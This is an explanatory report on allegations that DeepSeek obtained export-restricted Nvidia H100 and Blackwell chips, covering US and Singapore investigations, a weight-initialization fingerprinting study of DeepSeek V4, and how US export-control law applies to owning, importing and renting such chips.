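DeepSeek and High-Flyer could legally buy A100s and H800s before the bans on them, but H100s were never legal in China. Investigators have therefore mainly asked whether DeepSeek had H100s and, if so, who supplied them.

In January 2025, US officials started looking into how DeepSeek got its Nvidia Hopper chips. A month later, Singapore opened a fraud case, which many people linked to DeepSeek. Apparently no government has charged DeepSeek over the chips, reached a settlement with it or published a finding that it obtained them illegally. The accusations against it come from politicians, anonymous officials and press reports.

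### The Commerce Department inquiry

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used chips that are not allowed to go to China, according to one unnamed person cited in Reuters' *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips, source says* (2025). The same person described organised smuggling of AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the story gives no evidence that any of those chips went to DeepSeek. Reuters could not determine whether DeepSeek had used restricted chips.

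According to The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?*, Bloomberg reported the same day that White House and FBI officials were also trying to find out whether DeepSeek had bought chips through intermediaries in Singapore. The US government had been worried about smuggling before R1, although The Diplomat wondered whether the accusations were just a way for embarrassed American developers to cope. In December 2024, the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into how its most advanced products had ended up in China.

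Before his department had reached its conclusions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that DeepSeek had evaded the controls to build R1, and he promised a "very strong" response (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). DeepSeek had not yet said what hardware it used for R1.

The department has apparently never published a result. It may have found nothing it could prove or may still be investigating, so the lack of a published result is weak evidence either way.

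### Nvidia's sales to customers in Singapore

Singapore came under suspicion largely because it accounted for so much of Nvidia's reported revenue. Its share had risen from 9% to 22% in two years, according to The Diplomat. For the whole financial year to January 2025, Nvidia's sales to customers with a billing address in Singapore were $23.7 billion, or 18% of the total, according to Voronoi (2025), a website that publishes data graphics. That was more than the $17.1 billion for China. In January 2025, US lawmakers told the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, in a letter that countries like Singapore should face strict licensing requirements unless they were willing to crack down on shipments to China.

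Nvidia told Reuters, and its finance chief later told investors, that a billing address in Singapore does not mean the chips were shipped there. Voronoi notes that Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of its revenue. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to the country came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and went mainly to large companies and the government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Singapore's trade ministry cited Nvidia's statement that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained restricted products from Singapore.

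This explains why Singapore's share was so large, but it does little to show how DeepSeek got its chips, because DeepSeek's purchases would be too small to show up in such figures. The 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have cost about $300 million, or 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue of about $130 billion for the year.

Nvidia's accounts also show only the first sale. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell these to data centres, directly or through intermediaries, so a server can change hands after Nvidia has recorded the revenue from its chips. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, which Nvidia evidently could not tell from its own records.

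### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore police raided several premises on 26 February 2025 and arrested three men, whom prosecutors charged the next day. According to The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025), prosecutors accused two Singaporeans of conspiring to defraud a server supplier, and accused a Chinese national of fraud. The charge sheets did not name the supplier, but Singapore's media linked the case to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

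K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, answered questions about the case on 3 March. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. He said there was some basis for assuming that they had gone elsewhere, but he did not want to speculate. He would say only that he thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

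Shanmugam said Singapore had acted on an anonymous tip-off, not at the request of the United States or any other government. He called the case unrelated to the speculation about evasion of US export controls, but said the servers might contain items that those controls cover. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any of the chips had gone to China, and in particular to DeepSeek, he neither confirmed it nor ruled it out, saying he would be happy to share such information "at an appropriate time" if he had it.

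The Singapore case may never establish who really used the servers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Prosecutors have to prove the lie, but they may not have to prove who the real user was.

In June 2025 prosecutors asked for another eight weeks because the police were still following leads. Malay Mail (2025) put the sum involved at about US$390 million. The case has since grown to five people and six companies, as the table shows. The table draws on the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) and *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), and on AsiaOne.

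| Date | New defendants | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The chief executive and the head of sales of Aperia International; the man who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life | False statements to suppliers of servers |
| April 2026 | Aperia International's chief financial officer | Conspiracy with the two other Aperia officers to deceive Dell |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | False statements to suppliers; the individuals also face new charges, including money laundering for the three Aperia officers |
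| November 2026 | A director of Superphi, who was also chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial; both companies | Acquiring 917 servers that Aperia International had allegedly obtained by fraud |

The police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the Aperia officers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. In July 2026 the police seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. They believe about S$38 million of the money for the house came from the fraud.

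The police have not named DeepSeek in their announcements of the charges, but the dates and the number of servers would allow a connection. The alleged lies began in the month when the revised US rule took effect, so any Hopper chips as fast as the H100 would have needed a licence for export to China. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 during the period that the charges cover. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, as DeepSeek's own servers do, they held about 7,300 in total.

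But the same would be true of many other Chinese companies. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips across all buyers, and 10,000 H100s would be a small part of that. Even if the police showed that these servers had reached China, that alone would be little reason to think DeepSeek had bought them.

A wider investigation is still under way. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement of 12 November, the police are also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and six people who have all been abroad since the investigation began. The police wanted to know whether servers had gone on from Malaysia to somewhere else, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. They could not find out from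 Singapore's records alone, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for information.

The ministry complains that Supermicro has cooperated only to a limited extent, and that the US Justice Department and the FBI have provided little help despite repeated requests since 2025. Shanmugam told parliament in April 2026 that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about any local involvement in a US criminal case over AI technology diverted to China, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). Singapore's police were therefore short of American evidence while American lawmakers were pressing the country to do more.

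The ministry's November statement does not mention DeepSeek. Eleven days later, the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist for allegedly diverting chips to China, and Singapore's prime minister said the country would continue its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's chip industry rejected the suspicion in February 2025, before the Singapore arrests. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, said that Nvidia sells AI server chips only to approved vendors and vets how the chips will be used. "Everything is accounted for," he said, according to BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips*. If there was a leak from Malaysia, the industry did not know how it happened. His argument covers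 Nvidia's sales to vendors but not what later buyers do. In the Singapore case, prosecutors say that customers deceived Dell and Supermicro, both well-known suppliers.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia followed the rules and did not violate any United Nations trade sanctions. He promised little about chips, since the US controls are not UN sanctions. Malaysia also had reasons to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. It sells a lot of electronics to the United States, and its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said the same week that AI models such as DeepSeek's could increase demand for Malaysian data centres.

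After Shanmugam's press conference, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was investigating the claim that the servers had come to Malaysia, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025). In June 2025 the ministry said it was separately investigating whether a Chinese company, which it did not name, was using servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train language models, and whether this broke any Malaysian law. US rules generally allowed such remote access, so this could be legal even if the ministry confirmed it.

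### Accusations from Washington

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China alleged in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have obtained them by evading the export controls. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) attributes the number to SemiAnalysis. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the committee also cited a press report that the men arrested in Singapore had allegedly sold chips to DeepSeek.

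Neither source provides strong evidence of smuggling. DeepSeek or High-Flyer could have legally bought all of the 60,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate except the 10,000 H100s. Prosecutors in Singapore had accused the three men of deceiving suppliers, not of selling to DeepSeek.

The committee's leaders also asked Nvidia to identify customers from 11 Asian countries that had bought at least 500 AI chips since 2020, and to identify the chips' final users. Nvidia said it followed the US government's directions "to the letter".

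Two months later a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official also said that DeepSeek had sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, and was trying to gain remote access to American chips in data centres there. But the official would not say whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls, and gave no details about the shell companies. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips.

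The official's statement that DeepSeek had access to H100s could mean that it owned them or that it rented them. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had procured H100s after the United States banned their sale to China, though far fewer than the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify how many. It described the three only as familiar with the matter, so they may have been repeating the same government assessment as the official.

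Nvidia contradicted all four. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman said. Nvidia should know roughly how many H800s it sold in China, but would have much more trouble tracing H100s that DeepSeek bought from someone else. It also had an interest in denying that its chips had reached China illegally. If DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, as it reported, and ran other experiments on H100s, Nvidia could be right about the two models but wrong about what DeepSeek owned.

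DeepSeek could therefore plausibly have had a few thousand H100s, which would be consistent with Liang's total, but this is unproven. If it did, it probably got them after October 2023. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then, and Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle H100s while they could legally buy H800s that were nearly as good.

The House committee later obtained documents from Nvidia about its work with DeepSeek. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, described them in a January 2026 letter to Lutnick. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), Nvidia's staff gave DeepSeek extensive technical help, which Moolenaar blamed for undermining the export controls. But Moolenaar also wrote that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and looked like an ordinary civilian company, so Nvidia treated it as a legitimate partner.

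The most relevant line to the H100 dispute, from Nvidia's internal reporting, is that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same words appear in the summary at the start of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and the letter's other main quotation, about "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", appears later in that report. Nvidia's employees may therefore have copied both quotations rather than independently confirmed the figure. The letter does at least show that Moolenaar, who had Nvidia's records, still described V3 as a model trained on H800s. He repeated that DeepSeek runs on restricted chips, but for that he cited only the committee's own report from the previous April.

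The following month, a senior official accused DeepSeek of training its next model on newer Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

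## Whether DeepSeek's 2026 models were made on banned Blackwell chips

Unlike the H800s used to train V3, Blackwell chips have always needed a US licence for export to China, and nobody has reported that the government granted one. A Chinese developer that uses Blackwell chips must therefore have chips brought into China without a licence, or access to chips in another country.

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. Buyers allegedly set up servers in countries where Nvidia may sell them, waited for inspectors to check them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling far-fetched but promised to pursue any tip.

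The senior US official who accused DeepSeek two months later thought the chips were probably at a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how DeepSeek had got them or how the US government knew. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Herald, the official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that could reveal its use of American chips.

Both accounts come from unnamed people, and neither included evidence that outsiders could examine. But in both, the chips were in China. DeepSeek was reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. That fits the official's account but doesn't show which chips the data centre contains.

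### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4's hardware

The coming model was V4, which DeepSeek released in late April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

Press accounts disagree about the hardware. Tom's Hardware announced in a headline that DeepSeek had launched V4 "on Huawei chips". In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported that the team had used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. Neither story shows which chips DeepSeek itself used for training. A company can launch a model on chips that only run the finished product, and the Huawei-led team did further training on a model that DeepSeek had already made. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes progress in the model's architecture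 towards an all-Chinese set of hardware and software, but this does not show that the model was trained on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek disclosed less about training V4 than it had about training V3. The infrastructure and pre-training chapters of its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), give the models' dimensions, learning rates and token counts, but not the chips used for training, the GPU-hours or the cost.

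Those chapters mention Huawei's chips only when describing a method for running communication and computation at the same time, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method made a model run 1.5 to 1.73 times faster in ordinary use, and up to 1.96 times faster in some other work, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could therefore have used Huawei chips for part of V4's post-training, but the test doesn't show that it did. DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the software.

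Other details suggest that DeepSeek did its main training on Nvidia hardware. For the backward pass of training, its engineers gave each "SM" a separate area of memory. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processor cores on its chips. They also replaced Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication with their own. These details don't show whether the chips were Hopper or Blackwell.

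There is a weak hint of newer hardware in what DeepSeek wrote about communication. For V4, it dropped V3's limit of four servers per token and found that communication in each expert layer took less time than computation. For V4-Pro it calculated that one gigabyte a second of link speed is enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion FLOP a second:

50 gigabytes a second × 6,144 FLOP per byte ≈ 307 trillion FLOP a second

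In V3's cluster, the network between servers could supply each chip with 50 gigabytes a second. V3's chips averaged 343 trillion FLOP a second, so communication would probably have slowed V4-Pro on that cluster unless much of the traffic stayed inside servers. Nvidia's large Blackwell racks have much faster links, but so do Huawei's biggest systems, and DeepSeek didn't name the cluster it measured.

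V4's number format is even weaker evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can multiply directly and Hopper chips cannot. But DeepSeek wrote that on existing hardware, multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers is no faster than multiplying 8-bit numbers, and it had other reasons to choose the format, such as saving memory, whichever chips it used.

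### How a model's starting values depend on the chip

The first technical evidence came from V4's published weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a study of them on 12 November 2026.

Before training begins, every parameter needs a starting value. Developers use numbers that look random but that a program calculates from a single number, the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains the chip's role in this calculation.

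A GPU creates billions of starting values quickly by splitting the work among threads, which are streams of calculation that run side by side. The seed determines a separate list of numbers for each thread. In simplified form, the chip writes the first number from every thread, then the second from every thread, and so on. The table shows the result with three threads and with four, where A2 means the second number from thread A.

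| Position in the weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

From the fourth position on, the two orders differ, although each thread's list is the same in both. Someone who knows the seed can therefore work out the number of threads from the order of the numbers. In PyTorch, the widely used AI software that DePue examined, a large job uses 2,048 threads for each core of the chip, so the number of threads gives the number of cores:

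| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H800, H200 and the H100 in its SXM version (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then changes most of the starting values, though some only slightly. Parameters for vocabulary entries that never occurred in the training text can stay almost exactly as they were. Others change a lot but keep a faint statistical relationship with their starting values. *SeedPrints*, a separate academic paper, also deals with identifying a language model's seed after training, so DePue is not the only one who thinks traces of the starting values survive.

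### The search for a matching seed and chip

DePue knew neither the seed nor the number of threads for V4, so he had to find both together:

1. He looked for places in the published weights where traces of the starting values survive.
2. He calculated the starting values that a given seed and number of threads would produce and compared them with those traces.
3. He repeated this for about 6 trillion combinations and took the one that matched best.
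4. He tested that combination, without adjusting it, on parts of the weights that he had kept out of the search.
5. For V4-Flash and for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, he also generated the numbers on physical Blackwell chips.

With so many tries, some wrong combination is bound to match fairly well by luck. DePue measured the matches in sigma, a unit for how far a result is above ordinary random variation. He expected the best lucky match among 6 trillion to reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious because the standard bell curve gives about 7.3. He found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese companies. The strongest evidence for each model was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test he reported reached 20 sigma.

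On a bell curve, the chance that any of 6 trillion random combinations reaches 20 sigma is less than one in 10⁷⁵. Real data rarely follow the curve closely that far from its centre, so the exact figure is unreliable, but luck is still not a serious explanation for these matches. A flaw in the method would be a more plausible explanation, for example if it tended to give 148 or 152 cores for reasons unrelated to the chip.

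DePue checked for this by running the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched the disclosures every time. For one of them, Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia had said it used the GB200 for one phase of training, and the method gave 152 cores. This is good evidence, though a method that was wrong one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right.

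The method also gives results other than Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips. He found no sign of Nvidia hardware in LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained on specialised AI chips.

The most convincing check used real chips. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's parameters. The output matched 461 of them with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those matched bit for bit. He could not reproduce the rows on an H100. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows in Kimi K3.

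DePue found one other chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X, whose export to China the United States also restricts. The MI300X normally has a different number of cores, but an operator can set it to use 148 or 152, and DePue confirmed that the starting values are then in the same order as on a Blackwell chip.

However, AMD's and Nvidia's chips do one of the calculations slightly differently, so some values differ. DePue found 377 such values in V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but DePue thinks DeepSeek is very unlikely to have used AMD chips for it, because DeepSeek would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

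### Results for V3, V4-Flash and V4-Pro

| Model | Released | Cores | Matching chips | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper | Agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | Reproduced on a B300; AMD excluded |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | AMD unlikely but not excluded |

DeepSeek almost certainly created V4-Flash's starting values on Blackwell chips. The evidence for V4-Pro is somewhat weaker because DePue did not reproduce its values on a physical chip, but GB200s or GB300s are still by far the most likely source. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American chips, as the US official had expected, it missed the ones in these starting values.

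The result for V3 does not settle the older dispute about H100s, because the H800, the H200 and the SXM version of the H100 all have 132 cores and the method cannot distinguish them. The result is evidence against the H20 and the plug-in version of the H100, which have fewer cores. R1 adds no evidence, because DeepSeek built it from V3 and it inherited V3's starting values. The weights therefore narrow DeepSeek's first use of Blackwell chips only to the period between its work on V3 and the release of V4 sixteen months later.

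The two V4 models also differ from each other. DeepSeek apparently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system, probably in separate clusters. Nvidia sells B200s and B300s mostly in eight-chip servers, and GB200s and GB300s mostly in large racks of 72. The racks would be harder for a smuggler to hide, which makes it a little more likely that DeepSeek used V4-Pro's chips abroad. But the accusations against Moonshot suggest that it is possible to get racks into China.

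### How many chips V4 needed

DePue estimates that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips to train V4-Pro, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000, and 1,000 to 1,500 to train V4-Flash. Antipov gives about 3,000 for V4-Pro from the same study, so DePue may have revised the number. All these figures are based on the assumption that DeepSeek trained each model on the same kind of chip it used to create the model's starting values.

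The estimate begins with the same rule that analysts used for V3, six FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek reports 33 trillion tokens of pre-training for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for V4-Flash:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so V4-Pro needed about three times as much computing as V3, and V4-Flash about a quarter less. V4-Pro needed only about a quarter of the computing that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

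A GB200 peaks at about 2,500 trillion FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, two and a half times the peak of an H100. DePue assumes 35% utilization, which is what V3 achieved when measured against the 16-bit peak. The table shows how many chips it would take to train V4-Pro at that utilization and at two others.

| Utilization | GPU-hours | Chips for a run of 60 days | Chips for a run of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
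| 20% | 5.4 million | 3,740 | 2,500 |
| 35% | 3.1 million | 2,140 | 1,430 |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 1,500 | 1,000 |

DePue assumes that the run lasted two to three months. His estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips fits a run of about two months, while a three-month run at the same utilization would need about 1,400. DeepSeek has not disclosed how long it trained V4-Pro, and nobody outside the company knows how efficiently it used its chips.

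As a check, DePue applied the same arithmetic to V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But V3's utilization on H800s was about 35%, so the check mostly confirms that the utilization assumption suits V3. It cannot show that DeepSeek used a new generation of chips as efficiently.

The true number of GPU-hours could also be higher, because the rule of six leaves out the arithmetic for attention, and DeepSeek trained V4 on texts of up to a million tokens. Training was less smooth than for V3, as the model's error sometimes jumped and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved version. They then trained for a while with a method that prevented such jumps but took about 20% longer, though DeepSeek says the overall delay was negligible.

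DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without Blackwell chips. At the speed V3's chips reached, pre-training would have taken 7.9 million H800 GPU-hours, or about 160 days on the 2,048 H800s used for V3. That would have cost about $16 million at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for V3. V4-Flash would have taken 41 days on the same chips. The models' size alone therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek had better chips, and the case for Blackwell depends mainly on the starting values.

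The cost of training on Blackwell chips depends on whether DeepSeek bought or rented them. DePue uses a price of about $70,000 per chip, based on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells for the Chinese company ByteDance would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million. If DeepSeek rented the chips, it would have paid only for the hours it used. At $5 per chip-hour, for example, 3.1 million chip-hours would cost about $15 million.

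DePue's estimate is hard to reconcile with Liang's reported remarks to investors in May 2026, which imply that DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 Hopper chips when it trained V4. Measured by arithmetic speed, DePue's two clusters together equal roughly 7,300 to 9,700 H100s, and DeepSeek's older A100s and H800s add the equivalent of about 5,000 more.

These numbers would be consistent if DeepSeek rented some of the Blackwells and Liang counted only the chips it owned. The mismatch could also mean that Liang's figure is too low or that DePue's estimate, in which he has little confidence, is too high. It is only weak evidence of renting because both figures involve so much guesswork.

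### What the starting values cannot show

DePue's evidence concerns V4's starting values, which were set before training began. DeepSeek could have created them on one set of chips and trained the model on another. In principle, it could even have created them piece by piece on a single server, so the match alone proves only that DeepSeek had access to a few Blackwell chips.

A developer usually creates a model's starting values on the chips that will train it, because the software has to spread the weights over those chips anyway. DeepSeek would have had little reason to create them elsewhere. It probably trained both V4 models at least partly on Blackwell chips, as DePue infers.

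A developer can also train one model on several kinds of hardware. DePue found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of older weights that match Hopper chips but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300. V4's starting values can't show whether DeepSeek also used Hopper or Huawei chips later, particularly in post-training.

The starting values also cannot show where the chips were. A B300 leaves the same numbers in Malaysia as in Inner Mongolia. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of acquiring servers with GB300s and of using GB300s in Thailand. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the 152-core pattern that GB300s leave, but it would have the same pattern whether Moonshot trained it on its own servers or on rented ones.

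DeepSeek could have rented enough chips abroad to train V4-Pro. The 36,000 Blackwells going into a Malaysian data centre for ByteDance would be enough for at least 14 clusters of the size DePue estimates for V4-Pro. Owen cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. V4-Pro would have needed less than 1% of that number.

DePue's study therefore supports only part of what the US official alleged. DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, and it very likely used them for V4. But the claims that the chips were in Inner Mongolia and that smugglers brought them there still rest on the official, The Information's sources and perhaps Liang's reported remark that DeepSeek can get "some noncompliant chips". Whether DeepSeek's use of the chips broke US law depends largely on where they were and who owned them.

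### Reactions to the study

Neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia appears to have answered DePue's findings publicly. Nvidia's December 2025 statement does not contradict them, because Nvidia said only that it had no evidence of fake data centres. DeepSeek could rebut the main inference by disclosing which chips it used to train V4, as it did for V3.

Much of the press claimed more than DePue did. Barmann (2026) put training in the headline, *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, although DePue had established only where the weights began. Сизов (2026), in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, was more careful, noting that the developers might not have trained the models entirely on Nvidia chips and that the chips could have been in data centres outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers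 allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called it an open secret in the industry that Blackwell chips reach China "physically or virtually", and described DePue's evidence as strong.

By 16 November, four days after publication, no independent researchers had confirmed all the findings, according to Antipov. DePue once worked for OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, but anyone who can rent a B300 and an H100 can repeat his main test on V4-Flash. DeepSeek published V4's weights, and DePue has released his code and samples of the parameters.

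## When access to restricted chips breaks the law, and what governments did

US export controls mostly regulate the movement of chips. A company needs a licence to export a restricted chip from the United States, re-export it from another country, or transfer it to a new user within a country. Training a model on the chip is none of these, so evidence that DeepSeek used an H100 or a Blackwell chip does not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

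Using a chip can still be illegal under a US provision known as General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to buy, store or use an item while knowing that it was exported illegally. A Chinese company that knowingly trained on smuggled chips would therefore break US law even if it had no part in the smuggling. But American prosecutors can do little to a company whose staff and property are in China, so suppliers and intermediaries elsewhere face more of the legal risk.

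### Four legal categories

Chips shipped before a rule restricting them took effect, such as H800s shipped before the 2023 ban, are legal to keep and use.

A later change of user could complicate this, because the rules also cover transfers inside China. High-Flyer probably ordered most of DeepSeek's H800s. If it transferred them to DeepSeek after the 2023 rule took effect, it might have needed a licence. The case for a breach would be weaker if High-Flyer kept the chips and only let DeepSeek run programs on them. No official appears to have raised the point.

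Bringing restricted chips into China without a licence is the clearest breach. Shipments need a licence whether they come from the United States or a third country.

Until November 2023 the controls depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could generally buy H100s for use there. Since 17 November 2023 the seller has needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Companies and officials later disagreed about whether this requirement had lapsed for part of 2025 and 2026.

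**Remote access to chips abroad.** According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. A foreign data centre could therefore rent H100s to a Chinese customer that could not have imported them. But the Bureau warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew the customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. Large-scale remote access has needed a licence since 19 November 2026.

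### Where the allegations against DeepSeek fit

| Disclosure or allegation | Category | Legal position at the time | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 A100s, in use from 2021 | Bought before a rule | Legal | Probably nothing about the purchase itself |
| At least 2,224 H800s | Bought before a rule | Legal if shipped before the 2023 ban | A later shipping date |
| H20s on order in January 2025 | Bought before a rule | Legal if shipped before April 2025 | Shipment after that without a licence |
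| "Large volumes" of H100s | Unlicensed import, if they were in China | Illegal | Proof that DeepSeek rented them abroad |
| Shell companies in Southeast Asia | Foreign subsidiary | Sellers needed a licence | An independent owner that only rented to DeepSeek, or shipment on to China |
| Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | Unlicensed import | Illegal | A licence, or proof that the chips were abroad |

The last three rows are based on what anonymous officials told reporters. The chips behind V4 have no row because the evidence in the model's weights fits several categories. If a Malaysian company owned the Blackwells and rented them to DeepSeek in early 2026, the arrangement was probably legal. If DeepSeek's own subsidiary bought the same chips for the same building, the seller needed a licence. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly broke the law.

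Gregory Allen argues that DeepSeek had a reason to hide any H100s because admitting to having them meant admitting a crime. The distinction also limits his argument to H100s in China. DeepSeek could have admitted to renting H100s abroad without admitting to any breach, although it might have preferred to keep quiet for fear that the US government would end the practice.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Under the Bureau's warning of May 2025, even renting chips to DeepSeek could have needed a licence if the cloud provider knew that DeepSeek was training a model for that purpose. The official's claim is too broad to establish that any provider knew of such training.

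### The H20 and the H200

When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia said in its filing that officials were worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. DeepSeek may have influenced the decision, though the government's stated reason applied to China as a whole. R1 had come out less than three months earlier, and analysts had reported that DeepSeek was ordering H20s.

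The Trump administration reversed the policy in July. Becher attributes this to intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. Nvidia's rival AMD got permission to resume sales of its chip for China, the MI308. The government then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales, a condition that is unusual for an export licence and unrelated to DeepSeek.

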